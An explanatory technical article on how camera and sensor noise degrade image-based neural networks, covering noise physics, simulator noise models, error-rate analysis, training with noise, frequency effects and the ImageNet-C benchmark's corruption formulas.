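# Sensitivity of image-based models to input noise, and strategies that reduce it

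## How cameras produce noise and why simulated images lack it

An image-based model is a program that takes a picture and returns an output such as the name of the object in it or the next movement of a robot arm. Nearly all are now neural networks. Many are accurate on sharp, well-lit pictures but much less accurate once the camera adds noise, blur or compression marks that a person would hardly notice. Noise is the hardest of these to avoid because every camera produces some. It is a particular concern for models trained on computer-generated pictures, which usually contain none.

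A neural network takes a grid of pixel values as input and applies a long series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a training set (pictures paired with correct answers), measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Researchers then score the network on a test set of pictures not used in training. Its clean accuracy is the share of undegraded test pictures it gets right.

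Researchers often split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same cameras and lighting. A high test score is then weak evidence of how well the model will work in a dimmer room or with a cheaper sensor. Such a difference between the training images and those in use is called a distribution shift. A common precaution is data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random while keeping the correct answers the same, so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Adding artificial noise is an obvious choice, but real camera noise has more structure than the artificial noise normally used.

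### From photons to a number

The European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras (EMVA, 2021) describes how a pixel turns light into a number. During the exposure, photons strike the pixel and some of them release electrons. The fraction that do is called the quantum efficiency. A capacitor turns the collected charge into a voltage, an amplifier increases the voltage, and a converter rounds it to a whole number.

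Shot noise enters at the first step because photons arrive at random moments, so two equal exposures of an unchanging scene collect different counts. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average is typically off by 10, and one that collects 10,000 is typically off by 100. The noise grows with the light, but more slowly than the signal. It is the same for all cameras because it comes from the physics of light. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, accept a Gaussian approximation to the Poisson distribution above roughly 1,000 photons, but not in low light.

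Read noise comes from the electronics, is largely independent of brightness, and varies greatly with the design. Konnik and Welsh report that in high-end sensors the amplifier inside the pixel contributes about one electron of noise. Resetting the pixel before an exposure can contribute about 50, so many sensors read each pixel after the reset and again after the exposure, then subtract one reading from the other. Heat also frees electrons, and this dark current accumulates with exposure time. Konnik and Welsh report that the dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C rise in temperature. EMVA dropped a fixed doubling rule from its 2021 release because many modern sensors do not follow one.

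The final rounding adds quantisation error. It spreads evenly across one step of the digital scale and so has a variance of 1/12 of a squared step. Since the variances of independent sources add, EMVA's total for a pixel that has detected N electrons is

σ² = K²(N + r²) + 1/12

where r is the read noise in electrons and K is the gain, in digital steps per electron. The signal is KN. Neglect the rounding term and the gain cancels, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio:

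SNR = N / √(N + r²)

With a read noise of 5 electrons the formula gives:

| Detected photons (N) | Shot noise alone | Total noise | SNR | SNR if r were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.1 | about 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Noise from the electronics hardly matters in bright light, but at 10 photons it cuts the signal-to-noise ratio almost in half, to less than 2. Brightening a dark picture afterwards does not help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor. The same camera pointed at the same object can therefore produce nearly clean images at noon and very noisy ones at dusk. A single photograph can contain both conditions, for example in a window and in the shadow under a table.

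### Noise with a pattern

Unlike shot noise and read noise, fixed-pattern noise stays the same from frame to frame, because it comes from small manufacturing differences between pixels. Konnik and Welsh give a typical variation in light sensitivity of 1 to 2 per cent. At 10,000 electrons, 1 per cent is 100 electrons, as much as the shot noise. Averaging many frames removes the shot noise but leaves the pattern. In many sensors the pixels of a column also share an amplifier, and differences between these amplifiers show up as stripes. EMVA considers the name misleading because noise proper varies in time, and prefers "nonuniformity", but the older term remains in common use.

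Low light makes further structure in the noise visible. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models the noise in an unprocessed image as the sum of shot noise, read noise, quantisation error and banding, in which all pixels of a row share one random offset. It also includes an error that most noise models omit. A sensor gives a small positive reading in total darkness, called the black level, and the camera subtracts a recorded value for it. If that value is slightly off, the whole image shifts. Low-light software may multiply the pixel values by 100 to 200, which turns the tiny shift into a purple cast in the shadows. Averaging neighbouring pixels does not remove the cast, because the error does not average to zero. When Mohammadi and colleagues trained noise-removal networks on successively richer noise models, the results improved at each step,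 but a colour cast remained even after they included the black-level error in the training noise. The colours came close to the reference only when a separate network estimated and corrected the error before noise removal.

### What the camera's own processing does to noise

Most image-based models never receive the sensor's raw values. They receive a finished colour picture, and the processing that finishes it rearranges the noise.

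Demosaicking is the main cause of correlated noise between neighbouring pixels. Each pixel on an ordinary colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. If it estimates a missing red value by averaging the red readings to the left and right, each with independent noise, the noise in the estimate has a correlation of about 0.71 with the noise in each reading. An error in one reading therefore spreads to several pixels. The camera then smooths the picture to suppress noise, applies a tone curve, sharpens edges and compresses the file, and most of these steps also mix neighbouring pixels. EMVA's linear test method assumes that noise in one pixel is independent of noise in the next, so it excludes cameras that demosaick, denoise or sharpen.

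Averaging 16 pixels with independent noise reduces the noise to a quarter of that in one pixel. Averaging reduces correlated noise less and leaves soft blotches several pixels wide, which are easier to mistake for texture.

In *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation*, Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse a denoising network performs when its training noise leaves out the camera's processing. They simulated a phone camera in software, with stages for physical noise, demosaicking, denoising and post-processing, and used it to degrade clean photographs. They then trained the same network design on three versions of the noise. The first was plain Gaussian noise, independent from pixel to pixel. The second added a component that grows with brightness but is also independent between pixels. The third passed the noise through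 the simulated camera.

The test set consisted of real JPEG photographs from three phones, with roughly 20 to 25 scenes per phone. Jaroensri and colleagues made a clean reference for each scene by averaging a burst of ten low-noise exposures. They scored each output by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how close the output is to the reference. A gain of 3 decibels (dB) means half the squared error.

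| Phone | Photograph as taken | Trained on Gaussian noise | Trained on Gaussian plus brightness-dependent noise | Trained on imitation-camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 8 | 32.4 dB | 32.3 dB | 32.6 dB | 35.2 dB |
| Pixel XL | 31.2 dB | 31.3 dB | 31.6 dB | 35.1 dB |
| Galaxy S7 | 41.1 dB | 41.0 dB | 41.4 dB | 42.5 dB |

Training on realistic noise improved results by about 3 dB on the first two phones and by 1.5 dB on the Galaxy, whose photographs were already much cleaner. The middle columns show that the networks trained on independent noise returned outputs nearly identical to their inputs. To rule out a bug, Jaroensri and colleagues tested the same networks on pictures with artificial Gaussian noise, and they cleaned these well. The networks had learned to remove independent noise but not the noise in the phones' photographs. This is a pure case of distribution shift, because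 the training and test photographs were both noisy and differed mainly in the statistics of the noise.

Jaroensri and colleagues also switched off parts of the simulated camera one at a time. On the iPhone photographs, the score fell from 35.2 dB to 33.9 without demosaicking, 34.0 without post-processing and 34.7 without denoising. They call demosaicking and denoising the essential parts, but that ranking relies on how the pictures look, since removing post-processing lowered the score more than removing denoising. The evidence that the demosaicking method matters is stronger. With the simple averaging used in earlier simulations, the trained network scored 31.1 dB, worse than leaving the photographs alone. Two edge-aware methods gave 33.6 and 32.9 dB.

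This evidence all concerns noise removal, so the 3 dB figure does not predict the effect on other tasks. A classifier, for example, does not have to reproduce a clean picture and could tolerate a mismatch that ruins a denoiser. The study does show that saying a network was trained on "noise" is not specific enough. A single simulated camera also cannot represent all real ones. *ELVIS* (2025), a paper on tracking objects in dark video, models the sensor's noise but leaves out the correlated artifacts of later processing, on the grounds that they are unique to each camera's processor.

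### How a renderer makes an image

A simulator for training robots or vehicles produces images with a renderer. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes the renderer's input as a virtual scene made up of three-dimensional shapes, their surface properties, lights and motion. For each pixel, the renderer calculates how much light would reach a virtual camera from the surface in that direction. A ray tracer does this by following a line from the camera through the pixel to the first surface it hits, and from there to the lights and to other surfaces that reflect light onto it.

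The renderer computes each pixel's brightness as the mean of the Poisson distribution described above, without drawing a photon count from it. It also does not model an amplifier or a pixel that is 1 per cent too sensitive. Renderers that sample light paths at random can produce grain, but this fades as they take more samples and is unrelated to any sensor. Sensor noise therefore has to be added in a later step. *A physics-based sensor simulation environment for lunar ground operations* (2024) first produces every pixel with an ideal pinhole camera and ray tracing, then applies lens and sensor effects.

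According to *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), robotics simulators still typically render sharp, noise-free images. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a review of why robots trained in simulation struggle in the real world, states that many simulators use Gaussian noise of fixed variance, although real sensor noise depends on the scene, temperature and motion.

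Some simulators let users add noise to camera images. NVIDIA's *Add Noise to Camera*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, has the user attach a short script to the camera. The script adds an independent Gaussian random number to every colour value, with a standard deviation of a tenth of full scale, or about 25 steps out of 255, regardless of brightness. In the open-source robot simulator Gazebo, users add Gaussian noise to a camera as a post-processing effect, as *Render pass* explains. *Camera post-process presets* lists film grain among the adjustable lens and exposure effects in the driving simulator CARLA.

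In the worked example above, the true noise rises from about 6 electrons at 10 detected photons to 100 electrons at 10,000. If a simulation instead fixes the noise at 100 electrons everywhere, a region with 100 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, compared with 8.9 in a real camera. If it fixes the noise at 6 electrons, the noise in the brightest region is about 17 times too low. These comparisons apply best to raw images. A camera's tone curve often resembles a square root, which evens out shot noise across brightness, so a fixed variance is less inaccurate for finished photographs, although the simulated noise still lacks correlation between pixels.

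Augmentation libraries use the same simplification. By default, Albumentations' *GaussNoise*, a function for altering training images, draws independent noise for each pixel, with a strength picked at random between 0.2 and 0.44 of full scale. For comparison, Jaroensri and colleagues list the Gaussian component of a Galaxy S7's noise at ISO 800 as 0.007. The two figures apply at different stages of processing, and a developer can change the default, but the default clearly doesn't model the noise of an ordinary phone.

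Better sensor models exist. *TaCOS* (2024), a method for designing robot cameras in simulation, notes that the Unreal Engine lacks a realistic noise model and adds brightness-dependent noise after rendering, calibrated against a physical camera. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) adds shot noise, read noise, dark current and hot pixels, but it combines fixed-pattern noise with read noise in one random term, so the pattern does not repeat from image to image. In VisionSIM, Jungerman and colleagues render a clean sequence once and then apply interchangeable sensor models to it. Its model for ordinary cameras includes shot and read noise, motion blur, saturation and quantisation, and a user can change the exposure or gain without rendering again.

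What these models need is the parameters of a particular camera, and a developer who does not yet know which camera the robot will carry cannot supply them. That may explain part of the popularity of the Gaussian shortcut. Aljalbout and colleagues offer a way to state what it leaves undone. They define the perception gap as the difference between the readings a simulated sensor gives for a situation and the readings a real one gives, averaged over the situations the robot meets:

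G = E over s of D( O_sim(· | s), O_real(· | s) )

Here s is the situation, O is the probability distribution of sensor readings, and D is any measure of difference between distributions. Camera noise makes two photographs of a still scene differ, but a renderer without a noise step produces the same image each time. Even perfect lighting and materials would therefore leave a gap between simulated and real images. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the gap doesn't have to be closed entirely, since a model that tolerates the difference is enough.

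### Random corruption and adversarial perturbation

Tolerance can refer to corruptions or to adversarial perturbations, both of which may look like faint grain. A corruption is a degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that arises independently of any model and leaves the correct answer unchanged. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes, usually from a network's own weights, to make that particular network fail.

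They call for different measurements. For a model f, an image x and its correct answer y:

- Average-case robustness is the probability that f(x + n) = y when n is noise drawn at random from a stated distribution.
- Worst-case robustness is the probability that f(x + d) = y for every change d up to a stated size.

If a network correctly classifies 99 of 100 noisy copies of a picture, that picture counts as 99 per cent in the average-case score. It counts as zero in the worst-case score if the noise in the one misclassified copy is within the permitted size of change. Good results under random noise are therefore no evidence of safety against an attacker. A worst-case guarantee covers only changes up to the stated size, and the noise in a photo taken in a dark room may well exceed it.

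Training methods divide in a similar way. Liu and David describe noise injection, which exposes a learner to random disturbances, and a method in which a second program learns to disturb a simulated robot as damagingly as it can while the robot learns its task. Sensor noise is an average-case problem, but an average error rate needs careful interpretation when a camera runs continuously. At 30 frames a second, a robot receives 108,000 images an hour, so an error rate of one in a thousand means 108 wrong answers an hour. These errors can occur in a run because the fixed pattern and the light level carry over from one frame to the next.

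## What mathematical analysis says about noise and network outputs

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and gives one answer if the total is positive and another if it is negative. The effect of noise on this classifier has an exact formula. Modern networks are far more complicated, but many of them behave much like it when a given picture changes only slightly.

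### Noise and a linear score

Write the picture as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier computes the score

s = w·x + b

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and w·x is the sum of the products. Suppose that a positive score means "cat", and that a clean picture of a cat has a score of m, its margin. Now add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every value. The variances of independent terms add, so the score shifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The classifier fails when the shift is more negative than −m. For Gaussian noise this has the probability

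P(error) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the gap between the correct class's score and each rival's.

The ratio D = m/‖w‖ is a distance. If a picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, D is how far the point lies from the decision boundary, where the score is zero. Only D/σ matters for the error rate. With m = 1 and ‖w‖ = 4, for example, D is 0.25:

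| Noise σ | Standard deviation of the score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.00003% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 26.6% |

Doubling the noise from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the error rate by about 20,000, and doubling it again multiplies the rate by 17. A classifier can therefore appear unaffected by noise, then make far more errors when the light drops a little further.

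Camera noise is often correlated between pixels, and then ‖w‖ is not enough to predict the shift. The variance of the score is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records how the errors in each pair of values vary together. In a row of 224 colour pixels, or 672 values, that all have the same weight a, independent noise shifts the row's contribution by about 26σa, since √672 is about 26. A random offset shared by the whole row, like the banding in low-light sensors, shifts it by 672σa. If the weights in the row instead add up to zero, the shared offset has no effect, so the total amount of noise is a poor guide to the size of the shift.

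### Random and worst-case directions

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 has a total length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8. In the example above, this noise typically moves the score by only 0.4, because most of it points in directions that don't affect the score. An attacker who knows w can make a change of the same length in the direction −w, which moves the score by 38.8 × 4, or 155. This is 388 times the typical effect of the noise, a factor equal to the square root of the number of values.

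The attacker can reach the boundary with a much smaller change, of length 0.25. This works out to about 0.0006 per value, or a sixth of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square-root relation holds, up to constant factors, for linear classifiers with any number of classes. They also showed that an attacker who can use only k randomly chosen directions out of n needs a perturbation about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With 1 per cent of the directions, the factor is only about 10, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still be dangerous.

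Fawzi and colleagues' proof extends to neural networks if the decision boundary is flat enough. They measure its curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point; a larger ball means a flatter boundary. On four networks, with 1,000 test images each, the average perturbation was within 10 per cent of the formula's value even when k was a hundredth of n. Two-dimensional slices through image space also showed nearly flat boundaries, except where several classes meet. But the smaller k/n is, the flatter the boundary must be for the proof to apply. The curvature in those slices met the condition for k equal to a thousandth of n, but k is 1 for purely random noise, so the proof doesn't strictly cover such noise in these networks.

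This is mostly reassuring for camera noise, because an image can lie very close to a decision boundary and still need random noise hundreds of times as large as worst-case noise to cross it.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

The formula for the error rate also works backwards. If a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, the distance to the boundary must be

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

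Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this relation to argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation. In their example from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures with 3,072 values each, an error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 from the original picture, while a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away. Even a 1 per cent error rate under random noise therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

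Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on several of them. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1 per cent of noisy copies were misclassified. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a picture in the direction that most increases the network's error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and they found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong class, they found an error at 0.024, so the predicted distance for one wrong class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

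Ford and colleagues also give an argument that does not assume linearity. They apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how compactly a set can hold a given share of a Gaussian distribution, to the set of images that a model gets wrong. If the model fails on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below a half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit. The five models they tested were already close to it, so they could gain much more distance only by making fewer errors on noisy images. Even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the median distance to exceed 5 units.

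The theorem applies to noisy copies of a picture, however, not to the clean original. For clean pictures, the argument depends on approximate flatness, which some networks lack. Ford and colleagues examined one such network, trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training) of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network like this can resist small changes simply by rounding each pixel to black or white. This one did resist them, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model also departed furthest from the linear prediction, and its errors were further from the clean pictures than its performance in noise implied.

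The two kinds of robustness are therefore linked but not interchangeable. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) gives further evidence of this. It compares ordinary Gaussian noise in training with structured noise inside the network, and finds similar protection against weak and moderate attacks but less against strong ones.

### What training with noise does to the error

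Suppose that a network with output f(x) trains on noisy copies of x to match a target y. For small noise ε, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f + ½ εᵀHε

where the gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each pixel value, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. The terms with a single factor of ε average to zero, and independent noise leaves

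E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ (f − y)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f − y)∇²f

The Laplacian ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each pixel value. The first term is the ordinary error on the clean image, the second is a penalty on steepness, and the third depends on curvature and can be positive or negative.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the curvature term is negligible at the best solution. (His printed formula has half the coefficient given here, but this doesn't affect the argument.) With squared error and no noise, the best output for a given x is the average of the targets that occur with it. Noise changes this best output by an amount of order σ². Averaged over the targets, f − y is then also of order σ², even if individual errors are large, so the whole curvature term is of order σ⁴, which the approximation already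 ignores. The argument requires a network flexible enough to reach this solution and enough data to define the averages.

The remaining term penalises steep functions, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation. Bishop obtains a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers. For a two-class network that converts a score a into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), his penalty is proportional to p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². For a given gradient, this penalty is largest at p = 0.5, where the network is least certain, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

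For a linear score the gradient is w, so the penalty is σ²‖w‖². Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not make the score less sensitive to noise relative to its margin, because the margin would shrink too. The ordinary error term prevents this by keeping the score near its target, so training must reduce the penalty through a smaller w that gives the same score. If two neighbouring pixels carry the same signal, weights of ½ and ½ give the same score as 1 and 0, but reduce ‖w‖ from 1 to 0.71. Training with noise therefore favours averaging over pixels that carry the same signal.

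The approximation fails when σ is large compared with the distance over which f bends. For example, with f(x) = x² at x = 1 and a target of 1, the expansion gives an expected error of 4σ², while the true value is 4σ² + 3σ⁴. The missing 3σ⁴ is under 1 per cent of the true value at σ = 0.1, but 43 per cent at σ = 1. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp creases, where second derivatives do not exist, and the expansion misses the effects of noise that crosses a crease. Clipping noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 adds another error, because the noise in very dark and very bright areas then no longer averages to zero.

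Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the derivation to noise in every layer of a network and measured the neglected remainder. In small networks with 256 units per layer, the steepness penalty exceeded the remainder at every noise variance they tried, from 0.1 to 4. They also trained networks with the penalty in place of noise, and the test error followed a similar course. They compared the penalty with the remainder only in untrained networks and during the first 100 training steps, so the comparison is weaker evidence about large networks late in training.

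### Coarse and fine patterns

The steepness penalty applies equally to all directions in image space, but the content of pictures is not spread evenly across those directions. A Fourier transform splits a picture into a sum of striped waves, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Low-frequency waves are wide and carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. High-frequency waves alternate every pixel or two and carry edges and grain. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies. Independent noise has equal energy at every frequency, so it is strongest relative to the picture at high frequencies.

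Coarse and fine patterns both help to identify objects. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on filtered photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of object. One network exceeded 30 per cent accuracy on pictures reduced to blobs of colour, and another reached 50 per cent with fine detail that people can barely see. Training on clean pictures therefore encourages a network to use fine patterns, even though noise easily corrupts them.

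To map a network's sensitivity, Yin and colleagues add one wave at a time. Each perturbed picture is

x′ = x + r v U

where U is a single wave scaled to length 1, v is a fixed strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random for each colour channel. They measure the error rate over many test pictures, repeat this for every wave and plot the results as a square "heat map" with the coarsest waves in the centre. For a linear score the map would be a direct picture of the weights, because each wave shifts the score in one channel by v|w·U|.

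An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the coarsest waves. On ImageNet, some waves that changed a typical pixel by about 7 per cent of full scale reduced accuracy to below 30 per cent. Training with Gaussian noise made the network far less sensitive to fine waves but slightly more sensitive to the coarsest.

The steepness penalty helps to explain this. If cats and dogs differ by 10 units in a coarse wave and by 1 unit in a fine one, the network can separate their scores by one unit with a weight of 0.1 on the coarse wave or 1 on the fine wave. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 100 times as large for the fine wave. Training with noise therefore makes the network depend more on coarse patterns, which are what fog and loss of contrast mainly alter.

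Yin and colleagues tested the idea by placing filters in front of networks during both training and testing. A low-pass filter removed the fine waves and a high-pass filter removed only the very coarsest. They measured these accuracies on ImageNet pictures, averaged over five strengths of each corruption:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
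|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The frequency account fits the directions of these effects well but their sizes less well. The low-pass filter, which forces a network to use coarse patterns, improves accuracy under noise and blur and reduces it in fog, while a high-pass filter has the opposite effects. But although the low-pass filter kept only about 4 per cent of the waves, and so about 4 per cent of the noise energy, it raised accuracy under noise by 4 points, compared with 25 points for training with noise. Dependence on coarse patterns can therefore explain only part of the gain from training with noise. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) describes a clearer exception,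 in which a penalty on large weights pushed a network towards coarse patterns and made it more tolerant of low resolution, but its accuracy fell faster than the baseline's under Gaussian noise.

Yin and colleagues found their own counterexample when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became less sensitive to coarse waves on the heat map, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine patterns but not coarse ones, which make up most of the picture. Another likely reason is that an average spectrum doesn't capture how the waves line up or how the corruption depends on the scene.

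The balance also varies between datasets. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing fine waves hardly changed accuracy on corrupted pictures for most tasks, but had a larger effect on CIFAR-10 and TextileNet, a textile dataset. Heat maps from CIFAR-10, which many of these studies use, may therefore overstate how much fine patterns matter in other datasets.

### Attempts to remove the trade-off

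One approach combines networks with opposite strengths. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned one network on Gaussian noise and blur and another on contrast changes, then averaged their predictions. They also penalized rapid variation in the first-layer output of the network trained on noise and blur. Contrast training improved accuracy in fog without raising the error on clean pictures, so training on one coarse corruption can help with another, which did not happen in the artificial fog-noise experiment.

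On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average error on corrupted pictures was 39.1 per cent for a pair of networks trained without the extra distortions and 25.9 per cent for the specialists. Most of this gain came from training on the distortions, since the error was already down to 29.0 per cent when Saikia and colleagues trained both members of a pair on all of them. Specialists without the first-layer penalty had an error of 28.4 per cent, so dividing the distortions between two networks lowered the error by only 0.6 points. Every version needs two networks at run time.

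A second approach adds waves of all frequencies to the training pictures. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added them to AugMix, a method that blends several randomly distorted copies of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the average error over all single waves of a given strength fell from 28 to 9 per cent, and the error for the worst wave fell from 83 to 15 per cent. But the error on pictures with ordinary corruptions fell only from 10.9 to 9.9 per cent, and in tests on the related CIFAR-100 dataset, performance worsened on contrast and one type of noise. These results suggest that a nearly flat heat map only weakly predicts performance on real degradations, and Soklaski and colleagues also ask how reliable the Fourier view is.

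Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, also add random waves to pictures, but use a separate error term and, in some networks, separate normalisation layers for the altered ones. On ImageNet, their method beat AugMax, which searches for harmful distortions and needs more computation, by 1.6 points on clean pictures and 4.1 points on corrupted ones.

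In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to only one random square of each training image. On a 100-class test, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 21.7 to 48.7 per cent. Accuracy also rose by about 2 points each for fog and contrast, but fell slightly for Gaussian blur and snow. The loss of accuracy in fog therefore comes from particular training methods and is not an inevitable result of making a model resistant to noise.

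### What has to be measured

Analysis predicts that errors rise steeply once σ approaches a picture's distance from the decision boundary, that random noise does far less harm than worst-case noise of the same length, and that training with small independent noise makes the output less sensitive to small input changes. It does not supply the distances, which vary between pictures, so an average error rate measured at one noise level can give a wrong estimate at another. For example, if half the pictures lie 0.1 from a flat boundary and half lie 0.5 from it, the average error at σ = 0.1 is 7.9 per cent. If all the pictures had the same distance, this rate would imply 24 per cent at σ = 0.2, but the actual rate is 15.7 per cent, because nearly all the errors at σ = 0.1 came from the pictures near the boundary. Reliable estimates therefore require tests at several noise levels.

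Experiments are also needed to measure the size of the frequency trade-off, as the fog-noise result shows. The same is true of the effect of noise on networks that rescale their internal signals with averages recorded from clean pictures, since noise shifts those averages. All these calculations concern one picture and one output. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, so the probability of a single wrong output does not determine whether a small error in one frame will fade or grow over the following ones.

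## ImageNet-C and other tests with computed corruptions

Researchers can test a classifier at several noise levels by photographing the same objects in steadily worse light, but it is faster to apply computed corruptions to photographs with known labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) used the second method to create ImageNet-C, which became the usual reference test set. Most later tests of this kind use its corruptions, its five-step severity scale, or both.

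### The corrupted pictures

ImageNet-C uses ImageNet's validation photographs, which are separate from the training set. It applies 15 types of corruption to each photograph at five severities, producing 75 corrupted versions. Three types add Gaussian, shot or impulse noise. Four imitate blur from a defocused lens, frosted glass, camera motion or a fast zoom. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the four digital corruptions are contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Where possible, the corruptions also vary at random, so that every fog cloud is different.

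Corruption robustness is an average-case measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as the probability that a model classifies a corrupted picture correctly, averaged over corruptions according to how often each occurs in the world. They had no measured frequencies, so the benchmark gives all 15 corruption types equal weight. Noise therefore makes up a fifth of the overall score, whether the camera is used in a bright studio or a dark mine.

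Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. In earlier experiments, networks fine-tuned on one type of blur failed on others, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would overstate how well a network handles unfamiliar ones. They supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

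The rule against training on ImageNet-C's test corruptions is weaker for noise than it seems, because it permits training with uniform noise. A linear score sums the noise from thousands of pixel values, and this sum depends on the standard deviation of the noise but hardly at all on the shape of its distribution. Training on uniform noise is therefore nearly the same as training on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions. A later test set, ImageNet-C-bar, uses corruptions chosen to differ from the original 15.

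### Formulas for the noise

The software package YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the original code. Let x be one colour value of a finished picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let "clip" replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. The three noise corruptions are then:

- Gaussian: x′ = clip(x + σz), where z is a standard normal random number.
- Shot: x′ = clip(k/λ), where k comes from a Poisson distribution with mean λx.
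- Impulse: x′ is 0 with probability p/2, 1 with probability p/2, and otherwise x.

The number λ represents the photon count for a fully white value. Before clipping, shot noise has a standard deviation of √(x/λ).

| Severity | Gaussian σ | Shot λ | Shot noise at mid-grey (x = 0.5) | Impulse p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
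| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The noise at severity 5 is strong. Shot noise leaves only four possible levels for each colour value (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1). Impulse noise replaces red, green and blue values independently, so at p = 0.27 about 61 per cent of pixels have at least one replaced value.

Clipping also reduces contrast. At the strongest noise level (σ = 0.38), half the noise on a black value would make it negative, and clipping sets those results to 0. This raises the average black value to about 0.15. Clipping at 1 likewise lowers the average white value to about 0.85, so the contrast between black and white falls by about 30 per cent.

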